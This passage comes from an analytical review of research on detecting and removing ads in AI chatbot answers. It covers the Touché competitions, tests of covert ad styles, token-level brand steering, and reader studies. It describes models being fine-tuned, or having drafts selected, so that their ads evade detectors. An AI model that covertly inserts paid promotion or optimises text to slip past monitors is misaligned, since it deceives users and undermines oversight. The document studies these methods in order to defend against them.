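A more serious limit is that the same six models wrote the ads in both the organisers' training data and the test. The recall of 0.979 for the organisers' detector therefore measures how well it finds familiar kinds of ad, as did the near-perfect scores of 2024. Training on ads from six models instead of one may have made the detector more adaptable, but this test can't measure that. It also doesn't show whether a yes-or-no label works for promotion that the collection doesn't contain, such as a sales pitch spread over several answers or a rival product left out for money.

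It is also unclear which change between the collections hurt detection most, because the queries, search engines, products and ad-writing models all changed at once. The earlier detectors had lost little recall on topics left out of their training, which suggests that the new ad-writing models or the new forms of ad mattered more than the new topics.

### Whether the query helps

In *JU-NLP at Touché*, Dutta, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) gave the winning detector both the query and the response, then asked whether the response contained an advertisement. It scored 0.773, while their MPNet detector, which read only the response, scored 0.511. The difference seems at first to suggest that context helps detection.

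However, besides the query, the two detectors also differed in their base models, and the winner went through its training data once while the other went through it three times. The detector by Kim and colleagues also received the query, but its F1 of 0.636 was almost the same as the 0.639 that Kamani and colleagues achieved from the response alone.

Kamani and colleagues also entered another version of their large DeBERTa detector, which scored 0.332. Their two versions differed by 0.31 even though neither took the query as input, so the winner's lead of 0.13 is weak evidence that the query helped. A better test would train the same detector with and without the query and change nothing else. None of the three teams reports such a test.

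Giving a detector the query could even make some ads harder to detect. Schmidt and colleagues found that almost all the ads their sentence transformers missed were closely related to the query, such as one for "PNC Virtual Wallet" in an answer to "pnc online". Because such an ad matches the query, a detector that received the query might be more likely to classify the ad as part of the answer.

### Marking and removing the ad

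For 2026, Touché kept the yes-or-no task and added two more, finding the exact position of the ad in the response and rewriting the response without it. Teams could train on the published 2025 collection, and the organisers held back a separate set of responses in the same format for the test. Scores on the 2026 yes-or-no task are therefore more comparable to the 0.966 of the organisers' detector than to the 0.773 of the previous year's winner, which was tested on an unfamiliar collection.

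Marking an ad's position gives more detail than a single label. The ad in the cold brew answer occupies 390 characters across three sentences. A detector that found only the last two sentences would mark 327 of those characters, or 84%. It would get full credit for the label "ad" but not for position, which is scored by the overlap between the marked text and the actual ad. The extra detail need not make detection worse. Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) found that models trained to locate ads were also very effective at detecting which responses contained one.

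Some ads can simply be deleted. The cold brew answer is still a complete list of coffee makers without its last three sentences. The PlayStation example is harder because the ad replaced a sentence that described the game. Deleting the ad would leave the user without that description, so a good repair has to put some of it back.

Touché's workshop programme for September 2026 includes two papers by competing teams on these tasks. Samuel Stalder of the ZHAW team presented a detector that takes account of the query and uses "neutral reference embeddings", numerical representations of text that presumably serve as a baseline for ad-free answers. Ahsan Siddiqui and colleagues from the Code-Doctors team worked on removing ads.

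For the removal task, human annotators rate each repaired response from 0 to 2 on fluency, relevance to the query and correctness, and a language model rates the same qualities from 0 to 1. These ratings measure the quality of the repaired answer, not whether a reader would have noticed the ad in the original.

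## Tests that change the style of the ad

The 2025 competition left it unclear which of several changes had hurt the detectors' performance most. In their 2026 study of advertising styles, Heineking and colleagues kept the queries, products and surrounding answers the same and changed only the prompt for the ad, the model that wrote it, or both. They imitated advertisers who know about ad detectors and change the style of their ads to evade them.

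### Two dimensions of style

Marketing researchers have long distinguished the hard sell, which argues directly for a product, from the soft sell, which works through images and mood. Heineking and colleagues point out that this distinction mixes up how openly an ad promotes something with what it appeals to, so they treat the two separately. An overt ad tries to attract attention, for example by using very positive words or taking up much of the answer. A covert ad tries to influence the reader without attracting attention, perhaps by mentioning the product as one option among several. A rational appeal gives reasons to buy, such as a low price or a long battery life. An emotional appeal evokes pleasant feelings, such as nostalgia, or unpleasant ones, such as fear in an insurance ad.

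The two dimensions give four styles. These invented sentences show how each might promote the tea bottle from the cold brew example:

| | Rational | Emotional |
|---|---|---|
| Overt | "The Cold Brew Tea Bottle is the best choice for travel, with a huge 750 ml capacity!" | "Fall in love with summer mornings again with the gorgeous blue Cold Brew Tea Bottle!" |
| Covert | "Cold brew also steeps well in a bottle, and the 750 ml Cold Brew Tea Bottle holds about three cups." | "Cold brew suits a slow morning in the garden, whether it comes from a jar or a Cold Brew Tea Bottle." |

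Marketing researchers also count some ads as covert because they show a product without naming it. The study didn't test such ads, at least in the covert-rational style, where the prompt required the model to name the product.

### Nine new versions of the same ads

Heineking and colleagues started from the public test portion of the 2025 Webis collection, which has 1,904 responses with ads and 4,316 without. For each response with an ad, they kept the query, the original answer, the advertiser, the product and its listed qualities, and had a language model rewrite the ad.

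They gave four new prompts, one for each style, to an older and a newer group of models. That made eight test sets. For the ninth, the newer models used the collection's old prompts, which had specified the ad's position and its form, such as a follow-up question or a call to action. The older group included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. The newer one consisted of GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano, two Llama 4 models and gpt-oss-120b. (The older group wasn't quite the one that wrote the original ads, because a hosting service had withdrawn three of those models and the researchers had to use substitutes.)

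The covert-rational prompt asked for "a short, subtle promotion" and told the model to hide that it was promoting something. It also banned several openings, including "consider", "for those" and "such as". The ban removed a known clue, since Schmidt and colleagues had found that their detectors relied partly on "for those who".

Every test set contained the same 4,316 responses without ads. A detector therefore raised the same false alarms each time, about 43 for MiniLM, and only the ads could change its results. MiniLM's precision fell slightly, from 0.976 on the original ads to 0.965 on the hardest set, only because it caught fewer ads, which made the false alarms a larger share of the responses it flagged.

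### Seven detectors

The training data for all seven detectors included the collection's original ads but none of the new ones. Three detectors use Schmidt and colleagues' sentence-pair method, in which the model predicts whether the second of two adjacent sentences would follow the first in an answer without ads. Each training pair that contains an ad has a matching pair with the original sentence in the ad's place. The base models are MiniLM, MPNet and the newer ModernBERT.

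Two other detectors, built on BERT and ModernBERT, read the whole response and tag each word or part of a word. They use BIO tags, a standard scheme for finding names in text, in which B marks the beginning of a name or phrase, I the inside and O everything outside. Here the tags also distinguish the product, the advertiser and the rest of the ad. In "Cold Brew Tea Bottle by Bird & Blend Tea Co.", "Cold" gets B-ITEM, and "Brew", "Tea" and "Bottle" get I-ITEM. "Bird" gets B-ADVERTISER, and the rest of the company's name gets I-ADVERTISER. A sentence about the OXO coffee maker gets O throughout. For a yes-or-no decision, the response presumably counts as an ad if any word gets a tag other than O.

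The last two detectors are much lighter programs that might run on a phone. Both classify one sentence at a time and ignore word order. The random forest is a large set of decision trees that vote based on which words are present. The support-vector machine (SVM) turns each word into a list of 300 numbers that reflects its meaning, averages these lists over the sentence, and classifies the sentence by which side of a learned boundary the average falls on.

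Heineking and colleagues also tried simple word lists. A list of positive and exaggerated words from an existing dictionary did worse than random guessing, probably because ordinary product advice is full of such words too. A list of the 200 words most indicative of ads in the training data did better than the first list but worse than all seven detectors.

### Which ads got past which detectors

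The table shows each detector's recall on the original ads and on the newer models' ads in two of the four styles. The last column shows approximately how many of the 1,904 covert-rational ads each detector missed.

| Detector | Original ads | Overt-emotional, newer models | Covert-rational, newer models | Covert-rational ads missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, word tags | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.989 | 21 |
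| BERT, word tags | 0.983 | 0.991 | 0.905 | 181 |
| ModernBERT, sentence pairs | 0.977 | 0.992 | 0.808 | 366 |
| MiniLM, sentence pairs | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.627 | 710 |
| MPNet, sentence pairs | 0.926 | 0.949 | 0.592 | 777 |
| SVM | 0.812 | 0.724 | 0.508 | 937 |
| Random forest | 0.914 | 0.711 | 0.430 | 1,085 |

Covert ads were harder to detect than overt ones in all 28 comparisons that held the detector, the group of models and the type of appeal constant, and the difference was statistically significant in 26. Emotional ads were significantly easier to detect than rational ones in 20 of 28 comparisons. Heineking and colleagues suggest that a model needs extra words to create an emotional story, which gives a detector more text to analyze.

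Ads in an unfamiliar style were sometimes easier to detect. Four of the five larger detectors caught a larger share of the newer models' overt-emotional ads than of the original ads, the kind they had trained on. So these detectors had learned something about promotional language that carries over to new ads and works best when the promotion is overt. The random forest lost recall even on the overt-emotional ads, as one would expect from a program that had learned particular words.

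MiniLM's recall depended more on the style of the ad than on the model that wrote it. Recall fell from 0.938 to 0.871 when newer models wrote ads from the old prompts, to 0.709 when older models wrote covert-rational ads, and to 0.627 when newer models wrote covert-rational ads. The newer models' ads were significantly harder to detect than the older models' in 17 of 28 comparisons. The newer models all date from 2025, so ads from today's stronger models could be even harder to detect.

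The detectors also missed different ads. MiniLM and MPNet had the most similar misses of any pair, but on average both missed only about 45% of the ads that at least one of them missed. When one detector misses an ad, another often catches it, even if the two have almost the same design.

### How the study decides that a drop is real

Heineking and colleagues test each drop in recall with an odds ratio. Their worked example uses MiniLM and the covert-emotional ads from newer models. MiniLM detected 1,355 of these and missed 549, whereas it had detected 1,785 of the original ads and missed 119. The odds of detection are the number detected divided by the number missed, and the odds ratio compares the two sets:

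odds ratio = (1,355 / 549) / (1,785 / 119) = 2.47 / 15.0 = 0.165

A ratio of 1 would mean the new ads were as easy to detect as the originals. The 95% confidence interval here runs from 0.13 to 0.20, so chance does not plausibly explain the drop. Heineking and colleagues call a detector robust to a change if the interval includes 1, and they adjust for running 63 such tests.

MiniLM found 76% as many ads as before, not a sixth as many, as its odds ratio of 0.165 might suggest. The ratio can make a tiny loss look large when a detector starts out almost perfect. The word-tagging ModernBERT missed 22 of the same covert-emotional ads, compared with 3 of the original ads, which gives an odds ratio of (1,882 / 22) / (1,901 / 3), or 0.135. That is lower than MiniLM's, even though ModernBERT missed only 19 more ads than before and MiniLM missed 430 more. Neither detector is robust to this change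 by the study's criterion. The odds ratio helps show whether a drop is real, but recall is a better guide to how much the drop matters.

### Is the yes-or-no decision to blame?

The same covert-rational ads from newer models have an evasion score of 0.57 with the random forest, 0.37 with MiniLM and 0.01 with the word-tagging ModernBERT. Someone who tested only with MiniLM would conclude that the covert style hides more than a third of ads from software, even though ModernBERT finds nearly all of them.

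Like the success of the organisers' detector in 2025, this result is good evidence that the yes-or-no format did not cause the misses, because ModernBERT's tags are also reduced to a single decision about the whole response. Subtle wording did defeat many of the detectors, but how much text they processed and what they learned from it are more likely reasons than the format.

However, ModernBERT's training labels marked every word of every ad instead of giving only a yes or no, which may partly explain why it did so well. The sentence-pair detector built on a closely related version of ModernBERT had a recall of only 0.808 on the same ads. Even the older BERT did better with word tags, at 0.905, so the advantage probably doesn't come from the base model. But the word-tagging detectors also read the whole response instead of two sentences, and Heineking and colleagues think this context may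 explain their success. Training ModernBERT on whole responses with only a yes-or-no label for each would separate the two explanations. If it then did much worse on covert ads, coarse labels would be a problem in training, though not in the final output.

The test also provides little evidence about borderline promotion. The benefit of a finer output could only be measured on partly promotional responses, and the study has no labels for these.

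### Finding the exact words

Heineking and colleagues also checked whether the word-tagging detectors had found the right words. A detector gets credit for a product name, an advertiser's name or a stretch of other ad text only if it tags every word correctly. For example, tagging only "Brew Tea Bottle" in "Cold Brew Tea Bottle" counts as a miss.

By this measure, ModernBERT's F1 was 0.798 on the original ads and 0.691 on the covert-rational ads from newer models. BERT's F1 fell from 0.726 to 0.595. ModernBERT's score of 0.691 means that it often got at least one boundary or tag wrong, although it detected nearly all of the ads.

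The covert style lowered ModernBERT's F1 for locating the parts of an ad by about 11 points, but lowered its recall for detecting that an ad was present by less than one point. The yes-or-no score doesn't show this difference, which matters for an ad blocker that deletes text.

### Ads without an insertion step

In every test set, a model added the ad to a finished answer. A sentence-pair detector suits these ads because the added sentence may fit badly with its neighbours. Word-level auctions would not leave a separate ad sentence for the detector to find. Researchers have since built other systems that promote a brand while the model is still writing.

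In *AdSteer*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a system that compares the model's output, token by token, with a list of sponsored names. Once the model has written the first two tokens of a listed name on its own, the system adds a bias b to the scores of the tokens that would continue the name, which multiplies their combined odds of coming next by e^b. A bias of 2, for example, raises a 20% chance of continuing the name to about 65%. The system stops adding the bias when the name is complete or the model writes something else.

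Lin and colleagues report that their system scored 14.1% higher overall, on average, than the strongest earlier methods on a benchmark for ads in chatbot answers. It also used 22.5% fewer tokens than methods that rewrite the answer. *Token-Level Advertising* (2026) likewise has advertisers take part word by word. Its main tests use queries from the 2024 Webis collection, so a direct comparison with inserted ads should be possible.

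An ad from *AdSteer* could be just a brand name in a sentence that the model would have written in much the same way anyway. A word-tagging detector might still recognise the name as a product, but the text might give it no way to distinguish that name from the unpaid product names it learned to tag O. Heineking and colleagues expect word tags to work better than sentence pairs when an ad is spread through a response. That seems plausible, but they measured ModernBERT's near-perfect recall only on inserted ads.

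### The ad-free answers were not made harder

Using the same 4,316 ad-free responses in every test made the comparison between styles clean, but it meant that only the ads became harder to classify. The word-tagging ModernBERT raised only about 10 false alarms on the ad-free responses. Some of these responses were probably difficult by accident, since AI search engines sometimes copy a company's sales talk, but nobody had added hard negatives, which are ad-free responses chosen because they are easy to mistake for ads.

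Like the 2024 collection, the study lacks a control for inserted text. The same models could have inserted unpaid, factual sentences about products into ad-free answers to check how much of ModernBERT's recall of 0.989 comes from detecting inserted text of any kind.

Detecting ads can be much harder when the collection includes posts that look like ads but aren't. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *CHASM*, collected 4,992 posts from the Chinese social network Rednote. People judged 612 to be covert ads and another 1,127 to mention products without any intent to advertise. GPT-4o, the best of 15 models without special training, reached an F1 of only 0.597. It caught 84% of the ads, but more than half of the posts it flagged were not ads. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, reached 0.756 after training on the collection.

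These scores aren't directly comparable with ModernBERT's. People wrote the posts, which include images and comments, and all the tested models are from 2025 or earlier. The labels are also less certain than a record of which answers had an ad inserted. The annotators' initial agreement was 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and a single annotator got only 78% of the researchers' test questions right. Majority votes on the posts about products raised this to 94%. Some of the apparent errors may therefore come from wrong labels. Still, the many false alarms suggest that a large part of the problem is telling covert ads from honest enthusiasm, which the style tests barely measure.

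### Covert according to whom?

Heineking and colleagues cite the detectors' results as evidence that their four prompts produced four different styles. The results differed between the styles as the researchers had expected. For example, covert ads were harder to detect than overt ones. The researchers write that such differences "serve as empirical validation" of the styles.

This is circular if the question is whether covert ads are harder to detect, because the ads count as covert on the grounds that detectors missed more of them. The researchers did define the styles and write the prompts to match, so their expectation could have turned out wrong. The results show that the prompts changed the text in a way that affects detectors, but not that they made the ads harder for people to notice. The covert-rational prompt asked for a short ad and banned familiar openings, and either of these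 could make an ad harder for a detector to find without making it less obvious to a person.

No readers took part in the study, which is a serious gap because it defines overt ads as those supposed to attract the reader's attention and covert ads as those that are not. A basic check would have been to show people a sample of the ads, without the prompts, and ask them to sort the ads by style. A small blind labelling exercise like the one by Schmidt and colleagues would probably have been enough to show whether people can tell covert ads from overt ones when they are looking for the difference. It would not have shown whether someone who just wants a coffee maker would notice the ad.

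## Tests with ads written to escape a detector

An advertiser who wants to get past ad detectors can ask for a covert style, and can also run each draft through a detector and publish only the drafts that pass. The ad-writing task of the 2025 Touché competition tested something close to this. All three teams that entered used automatic judgements of how detectable their ads were, either to choose between drafts or to train the model that wrote them.

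### The evasion scores

Kiesel and colleagues gave each team's system 100 queries. Each query came with 20 to 100 retrieved passages and up to four products to advertise. The system wrote a separate answer for each product, plus answers with no ad, for 367 responses. The published rates fit a split of 267 responses with an ad and 100 without.

The organisers then ran their ModernBERT detector over all the responses. The teams did not have this detector while building their systems. A submission's evasion score is the share of its ads that the detector missed. In the table, TeamCMU is Kim and colleagues, and Git Gud is Kamani and colleagues. The counts are approximations derived from the published precision and recall.

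| Submission | Evasion score | Ads missed, of about 267 | Ad-free answers flagged, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JU-NLP, second version | 0.279 | 74 | 0 |
| JU-NLP, first version | 0.170 | 45 | 1 |
| TeamCMU | 0.142 | 38 | 50 |
| Git Gud, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.090 | 24 | 10 |
| Git Gud, Qwen3 4B | 0.082 | 22 | 4 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.004 | 1 | 68 |

The baseline is deliberately crude. It copies the most relevant passage and adds a stock sentence that begins "For those interested in", according to slides by Heineking and colleagues. The detector missed one of these ads. The winner's lead is large enough that it is unlikely to be luck, but the gap between second and third place is about seven ads and could easily be luck.

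Even the best submission hid little more than a quarter of its ads from this detector. That is a modest result for systems built to evade detection, but they all used small models of between four and about seven billion parameters. A current frontier model might do much better.

The evasion score does not include the last column, which matters a good deal for TeamCMU because the detector flagged about half of that team's ad-free answers. When the organisers read a sample of the false alarms, they found 26 that were apparently triggered by bold type or a heading, and 21 of these came from TeamCMU.

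If formatting set off the detector in half of TeamCMU's answers with ads too, whatever the ads were like, then the 38 undetected ads would all come from the other half, about 133 answers. The evasion rate there would be about 28%, level with the winner's. This is only a supposition, but bold type may have determined which team came first.

### Leaving out the ad counts as hiding it

The evasion score is calculated as if every answer that should contain an ad does contain one, so a system that ignored the product and gave its ordinary answer would score very well. The detector flagged none of the ad-free answers from JU-NLP's second version, so that version could have scored close to 1 without advertising anything.

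The JU-NLP team was aware of this problem. It had fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model, on pairs of the model's own answers, with another copy of Mistral judging which answer in each pair hid the ad better. The feedback therefore came from a general language model, not an ad detector. For comparison, the team also ran the official test on several models it had not fine-tuned.

*JU-NLP at Touché* concludes that the second fine-tuned version "clearly outperformed" everything else. The paper's own chart doesn't support this. Untuned Mistral 7B has an evasion score of 0.27 there, against 0.28 for the fine-tuned version, and untuned Llama 3.2, with only three billion parameters, has 0.29. The paper also defines a combined "stealth score":

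stealth score = (false negative rate + precision + (1 − recall)) / 3

The false negative rate equals 1 − recall, so this measure counts evasion twice and precision once. The fine-tuned model and untuned Llama are also level on this measure, at about 0.52.

The team suggests that the untuned models may have left out promotional language by accident. That is plausible, particularly for a model as small as Llama 3.2 3B, but the paper gives no count of the omissions. Without one, it isn't clear how much the fine-tuning helped, or whether some of the winner's 74 escapes were omissions too. The organisers found that the vast majority of the submitted answers they read were valid and relevant to the query. This is only weak evidence against widespread omission, because an answer can be relevant without mentioning the product.

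A simple remedy would be to have someone check that each answer mentions the product and says something favourable about it, and to calculate the score only from the answers that pass. A program could check for the mention, at least for products with a distinctive name.

### Choosing the least detectable of ten drafts

TeamCMU's own experiments show most clearly what feedback from a detector can do. Kim and colleagues trained six versions of an ad detector and tested them on ads that Qwen2.5 7B had written into its own answers. They ran most of the tests at two temperatures, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. The figures below are for the higher temperature, 1.0.

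The first version of the detector, trained only on the 2024 Webis collection, was about 98% accurate there but caught only 34.93% of the newly written ads. The fourth of the five later versions caught 91.85%. Its training data also included ads written by five models in a range of styles, along with the team's hard positives (indirect promotions) and hard negatives. It was trained on these examples in order of difficulty.

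Most of the improvement came without the hard examples. A version trained on ads from the five models, but without hard positives or hard negatives, caught 86.77%. A version trained on all of the material, but not ordered by difficulty, caught 85.31%. Qwen2.5 7B, which wrote the test ads, was also one of the five models, so the improved detectors had been trained on its ads. The gain from 35% to 92% may therefore come more from training on ads by the same model than from an improved ability to detect subtle promotion.

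(All these percentages are shares of ads caught and don't include false alarms. But the 91.85% detector was also TeamCMU's entry in the official detection task, where its precision was 0.945, so it wasn't simply flagging everything.)

Kim and colleagues then used this detector in two ways to make their own ads harder to detect. In one, they fine-tuned the ad-writing model on drafts that the detector had scored as least likely to contain an ad. In the other, they had the unchanged model write ten drafts for each ad and kept the one with the lowest score. The table shows the share of ads caught by three of the six detectors.

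| What the detector learned from | One draft | Fine-tuned writer | Best of ten drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 collection only | 34.93% | 18.87% | 32.24% |
| Also ads from five models | 86.77% | 66.16% | 54.35% |
| Also hard examples, in order of difficulty (the detector that chose the drafts) | 91.85% | 61.94% | 49.78% |

Keeping the best of ten drafts cut detection from 91.85% to 49.78%. Kim and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that the ads were integrated more seamlessly. A calculation from their figures, which the paper doesn't make, suggests a less flattering explanation.

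A single draft escapes the detector 8.15% of the time. If the ten drafts escape or fail independently of one another, the chance that the detector catches all ten is

0.9185¹⁰ = 0.43

In the remaining 57% of cases, at least one draft escapes, and the system always picks one that does because it keeps the draft with the lowest score. Picking from ten ordinary drafts should therefore produce an evasion rate of about 57%, even though the model writes no better than before. The actual rate was 50%. With twenty drafts, the same calculation gives 82%.

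The actual rate is probably lower because the drafts aren't independent. They all promote the same product in the same answer, and some combinations of product and answer are hard to disguise in any draft. In the extreme case, where 8.15% of the combinations always escaped detection and the rest never did, the rate with ten drafts would still be 8.15%.

The results at the lower temperature, 0.5, fit this explanation. A single draft escaped 10.98% of the time. If the drafts were independent, at least one of ten would have escaped 69% of the time, but the actual rate was only 52%. A lower temperature makes the drafts more alike, so there is less to choose from.

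Selection could still favour ads that are better hidden in general, in which case the chosen drafts should also be harder for other detectors to catch. Detection fell by 22 to 33 percentage points for the four other detectors trained on TeamCMU's additional ads, but by less than three points for the one trained only on the 2024 collection. The chosen drafts seem to have exploited weaknesses that the related detectors shared and the unrelated one mostly didn't have.

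Fine-tuning did lower the older detector's rate, from 34.93% to 18.87%, so it must have changed the writing in a way that affected more than the detectors trained on TeamCMU's data. The promotion may have become subtler, or there may be less of it, since a draft that barely mentions the product or leaves it out is likely to get the lowest score. Fine-tuning and choosing the best of ten drafts both favor ads that fail to promote the product as well as ads that hide the promotion well, and a detector's score can't distinguish between them.

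### The same ads, other detectors

TeamCMU entered the best-of-ten system in the competition. Its own detector had caught 49.78% of such ads, but the organisers' detector caught 85.8% of the ones the team submitted. The two figures come from different queries and products, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to the detectors.

The organisers also ran every team's detectors on every team's ads. On TeamCMU's submitted ads, the team's own detector caught 22.5% and the organisers' caught 85.8%. Part of this difference must arise because the organisers' detector was more likely to flag anything TeamCMU wrote. It flagged about 50 of the team's 100 ad-free answers, while TeamCMU's detector flagged about three. Even allowing for this, the organisers' detector identified many of the ads that TeamCMU had picked because they escaped a different detector.

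TeamCMU's detector caught 22.5% of the submitted ads, against 49.78% in the team's own test. Picking the best of ten drafts magnifies small changes in how often the detector catches a single draft. If the drafts were independent, a detector that caught 86% of single drafts would catch all ten, and therefore the best one, about 22% of the time (0.86¹⁰). A drop from 92% to 86% on single drafts, which a new set of queries could easily cause, would be enough to explain the lower result.

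The next table gives the evasion scores that each submission would have received from five different detectors.

| Detector | JU-NLP, second version | JU-NLP, first version | TeamCMU | Git Gud, Qwen2.5 | Git Gud, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' ModernBERT | 0.279 | 0.170 | 0.142 | 0.090 | 0.082 |
| JU-NLP's DeBERTa | 0.277 | 0.386 | 0.288 | 0.303 | 0.191 |
| TeamCMU's DeBERTa | 0.382 | 0.461 | 0.775 | 0.322 | 0.195 |
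| Git Gud's RoBERTa | 0.712 | 0.813 | 0.918 | 0.487 | 0.262 |
| Organisers' MiniLM baseline | 0.804 | 0.713 | 0.689 | 0.943 | 0.704 |

Four different submissions come first in the five rows. The Git Gud submission that used Qwen2.5 came fourth in the competition but would have won with MiniLM as the judge. TeamCMU's ads score 0.142 in one row and 0.918 in another.

Before the competition, Kamani and colleagues (Git Gud) tested 169 of their responses with the MiniLM baseline, which caught 22.2% of the ads. They took this as a sign that many of their subtler ads had evaded detection as intended. The organisers' detector then caught 91% and 92% of the ads in their two submissions. MiniLM had also missed more than half of the ads in the detection test, so its low catch rate was not strong evidence that Git Gud's ads were subtle.

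Git Gud also checked each ad with its own RoBERTa detector and rewrote any it flagged, up to ten times. The same detector still caught 51% of the ads in one of the team's submissions and 74% in the other, far more than in any other team's, even though this method should have worked much as TeamCMU's selection did.

One possible reason is that the rewrites were too similar to offer a real choice, since the system always adds a sentence that names the product and its qualities. Another is that the detector was very good at spotting this kind of sentence. If the rewrites were independent, a detector that caught 97% of them would still catch all ten about 74% of the time. Either way, using a detector's feedback to write an ad doesn't guarantee that the ad will evade that detector.

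Evasion depends so much on the detector because each one learns clues from its own examples. A draft that lacks the clues one detector uses may contain many that another uses.

This is moderately good news for users. An advertiser who can test drafts on a particular ad blocker will get past it fairly often, but will have less success against a blocker they can't test on. The results also suggest that the competition would work better if it used several good detectors with different training and gave credit only for ads that all of them miss. The organisers would have to exclude detectors that flag almost everything, such as one by Al Bouhairi and Alhamzeh that caught 97.8% of TeamCMU's ads but also flagged about 95 of the team's 100 ad-free answers.

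### What the organisers found by reading the answers

For each submission, the organisers read up to 40 ads that their detector had missed, up to 40 false alarms, and ten correct decisions of each kind. This sample overrepresents the detector's mistakes, so its counts can't be used to estimate how common a problem was among all the responses.

Kiesel and colleagues found nine answers, seven from Git Gud's Qwen3 system and two from its Qwen2.5 system, in which the model had left some of its reasoning, such as a list of the qualities to advertise or thoughts on where best to put the ad. (The slides mention only seven.) Users should never see such text, and a discussion of where to place an ad is an obvious sign of one. The evasion score has no penalty for leaked reasoning, whether or not the detector caught these answers.

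In 20 other answers, the model attached the advertised qualities to the wrong thing. This happened only with very general products such as "health insurance plan", which have no brand name to attach the qualities to. For example, a system asked to promote a health insurance plan as affordable might write that visiting a clinic is affordable. The advertiser would get nothing for its money, and a careful reader might find the sentence odd. The organisers report that their detector labelled these answers ad-free, so the mistake improved the system's score.

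Another 20 ads escaped because the product was almost identical to the subject of the query. For example, one query was about whether you could play online games with the PS4 console, and the product to advertise was the "PlayStation 4 console", which any sensible answer would mention. The way these ads were written had little to do with why they escaped.

The organisers examined about 165 missed ads, so these two groups make up roughly a quarter of them if they don't overlap. Some of the other misses look more like successful disguise. The detector tended to miss ads whose praise was spread through the whole answer, and ads that began with a connecting phrase such as "in addition", which made them look like part of the explanation.

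None of this shows how noticeable the ads were, because the organisers knew which product each answer was supposed to promote. Kamani and colleagues admit that some of their insertions were forced and disrupted the surrounding text. Even in an example they present as seamless, the insertion is noticeable. In a passage about online banks, the added sentence recommends a TD bank account as "an option that aligns with these needs", although the passage hasn't mentioned anyone's needs.

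A detector trained on other material could easily miss that phrase, while someone reading about banks might notice it. Touché dropped the ad-writing task in 2026, so there is no second round of such ads to examine.

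## User studies of what readers notice

Only a study with human readers can show whether someone reading about banks would notice the TD Bank sentence. Several teams have shown ads in chatbot answers to people who weren't expecting any, and in the two studies with the clearest counts, most people didn't mention advertising. Readers did recognise some ads, though. A few of the most striking figures from these studies also don't measure what they appear to.

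### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to start learning the guitar, and the answer includes a paid plug for an online course. The reader may notice the brand, and may also recognise the mention as an ad. They may trust the answer less. The plug may also influence them to sign up for the course, or at least to lean towards it.

Noticing a brand, recognising an ad, trusting the answer less and deciding against the product can each happen without the others. One participant in the study by Tang and colleagues wrote, "I did notice coursera and linkedIn but never felt it was sponsored". The participant assumed that the chatbot had named the two brands because they were popular and trustworthy, and saw no reason to trust the answer less. Someone else might recognise an ad and still buy the product because they already needed it.

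The word "notice" can blur these differences. In the study, at least two thirds of the people in every group that received ads noticed products or brands. Two of the researchers later wrote an article for general readers titled *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads into its responses* (Tang and Shin, 2026). That title is fair only if "notice" means recognising an ad.

### Asking about ads changes what people look for

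Asking readers "did you see an ad?" can overstate ad recognition, because readers learn from the question that there may have been one. They then search their memory of the answer for anything that could qualify, and almost any brand name will do. Someone who read the PlayStation sentence without suspecting an ad might now sincerely say yes.

The questionnaire used by Tang and colleagues did not mention advertising until late. They report that participants mostly began to see the ads negatively once the questions turned to products and ads. The same person could therefore seem satisfied or suspicious, depending on which part of the questionnaire the researchers analysed.

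People can also remember seeing things that weren't there. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults chat with a bot that argued for a political policy. Some saw a label saying that the content was AI-generated, but 29.5% of those who saw no label later said they had seen one. This mistake was easy to make because the label was about AI and nearly everyone knew they were talking to a chatbot. Asking readers about ads could produce similar false memories, particularly after an answer full of brand names.

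A control group that reads the same answer without the ad makes it possible to correct for this. Suppose 50% of the people who read the version with the ad say they saw one, and so do 30% of the people who read the version without it. If people who missed the ad also say yes 30% of the time, the share r who really recognised it satisfies

r + (1 − r) × 0.30 = 0.50

which gives r = 0.29. The raw figure of 50% would be much too high.

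Researchers can instead ask nothing about ads and wait for participants to bring them up. This avoids suggesting that ads were present, but it misses everyone who recognised an ad and didn't think it worth mentioning.

### What people report without a warning

Zelch and colleagues used three kinds of query: general questions such as how to lose weight, popular searches such as "Rafael Nadal", and recipes. The study included 50 texts with ads or product placements from each of GPT-4 and YouChat, and at least five people rated each text. One instruction for adding an ad was to "subtly mention" Samsung in one place without using the words "like" or "such as".

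The researchers indirectly measured how obtrusive the ads were, using comments that participants made before learning that the texts contained ads. In those comments, 115 of the 175 participants (66%) did not refer to the ads.

The one-in-three share of participants who commented is not the chance of recognising a single ad, because most people probably had several chances to comment. A hundred texts with at least five raters each make at least 500 readings, or nearly three per participant. If everyone read three texts and each reading had the same independent chance of prompting a remark, a chance of only 13% per text would produce about 60 commenters. On the other hand, the comment box was optional, and some people who recognised an ad presumably left it empty. The count also includes remarks such as "mentioning Samsung at the end seemed strange and out of context", which clearly show that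 the reader noticed the brand but may not show that they recognised an ad.

Even after the disclosure, people did not all find the same ads. For an answer to "What to watch?", all five raters listed Netflix as advertised, but only three listed Samsung and three listed Disney+.

In *Ads That Talk Back*, earlier titled *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues had 179 people use a chatbot for about half an hour instead of reading finished text. The researchers told participants that the study was assessing the chatbot's personality. Participants completed three set tasks, such as making a meal plan or drafting a cover letter, then a task of their own, and then used the chatbot freely for three minutes. One group saw no ads, another saw unlabelled ads, and a third saw ads with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of the answer. Half of each group used GPT-4o and half used the older GPT-3.5,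 making six groups of about 30 people.

There were nearly eight ads per conversation. The share of participants who noticed products or brands ranged from 66.67% to 87.50% across the four groups with ads. Participants were asked about products and brands, so these figures measure prompted noticing.

Tang and colleagues say that fewer people recognised the mentions as advertising. They support this partly with quotations, which are convincing, and partly with the finding that 67.04% of participants generally trusted the chatbot. The trust figure is much weaker evidence, because it covers all 179 participants, including those who saw no ads, and because a person can trust a chatbot while knowing that it advertises.

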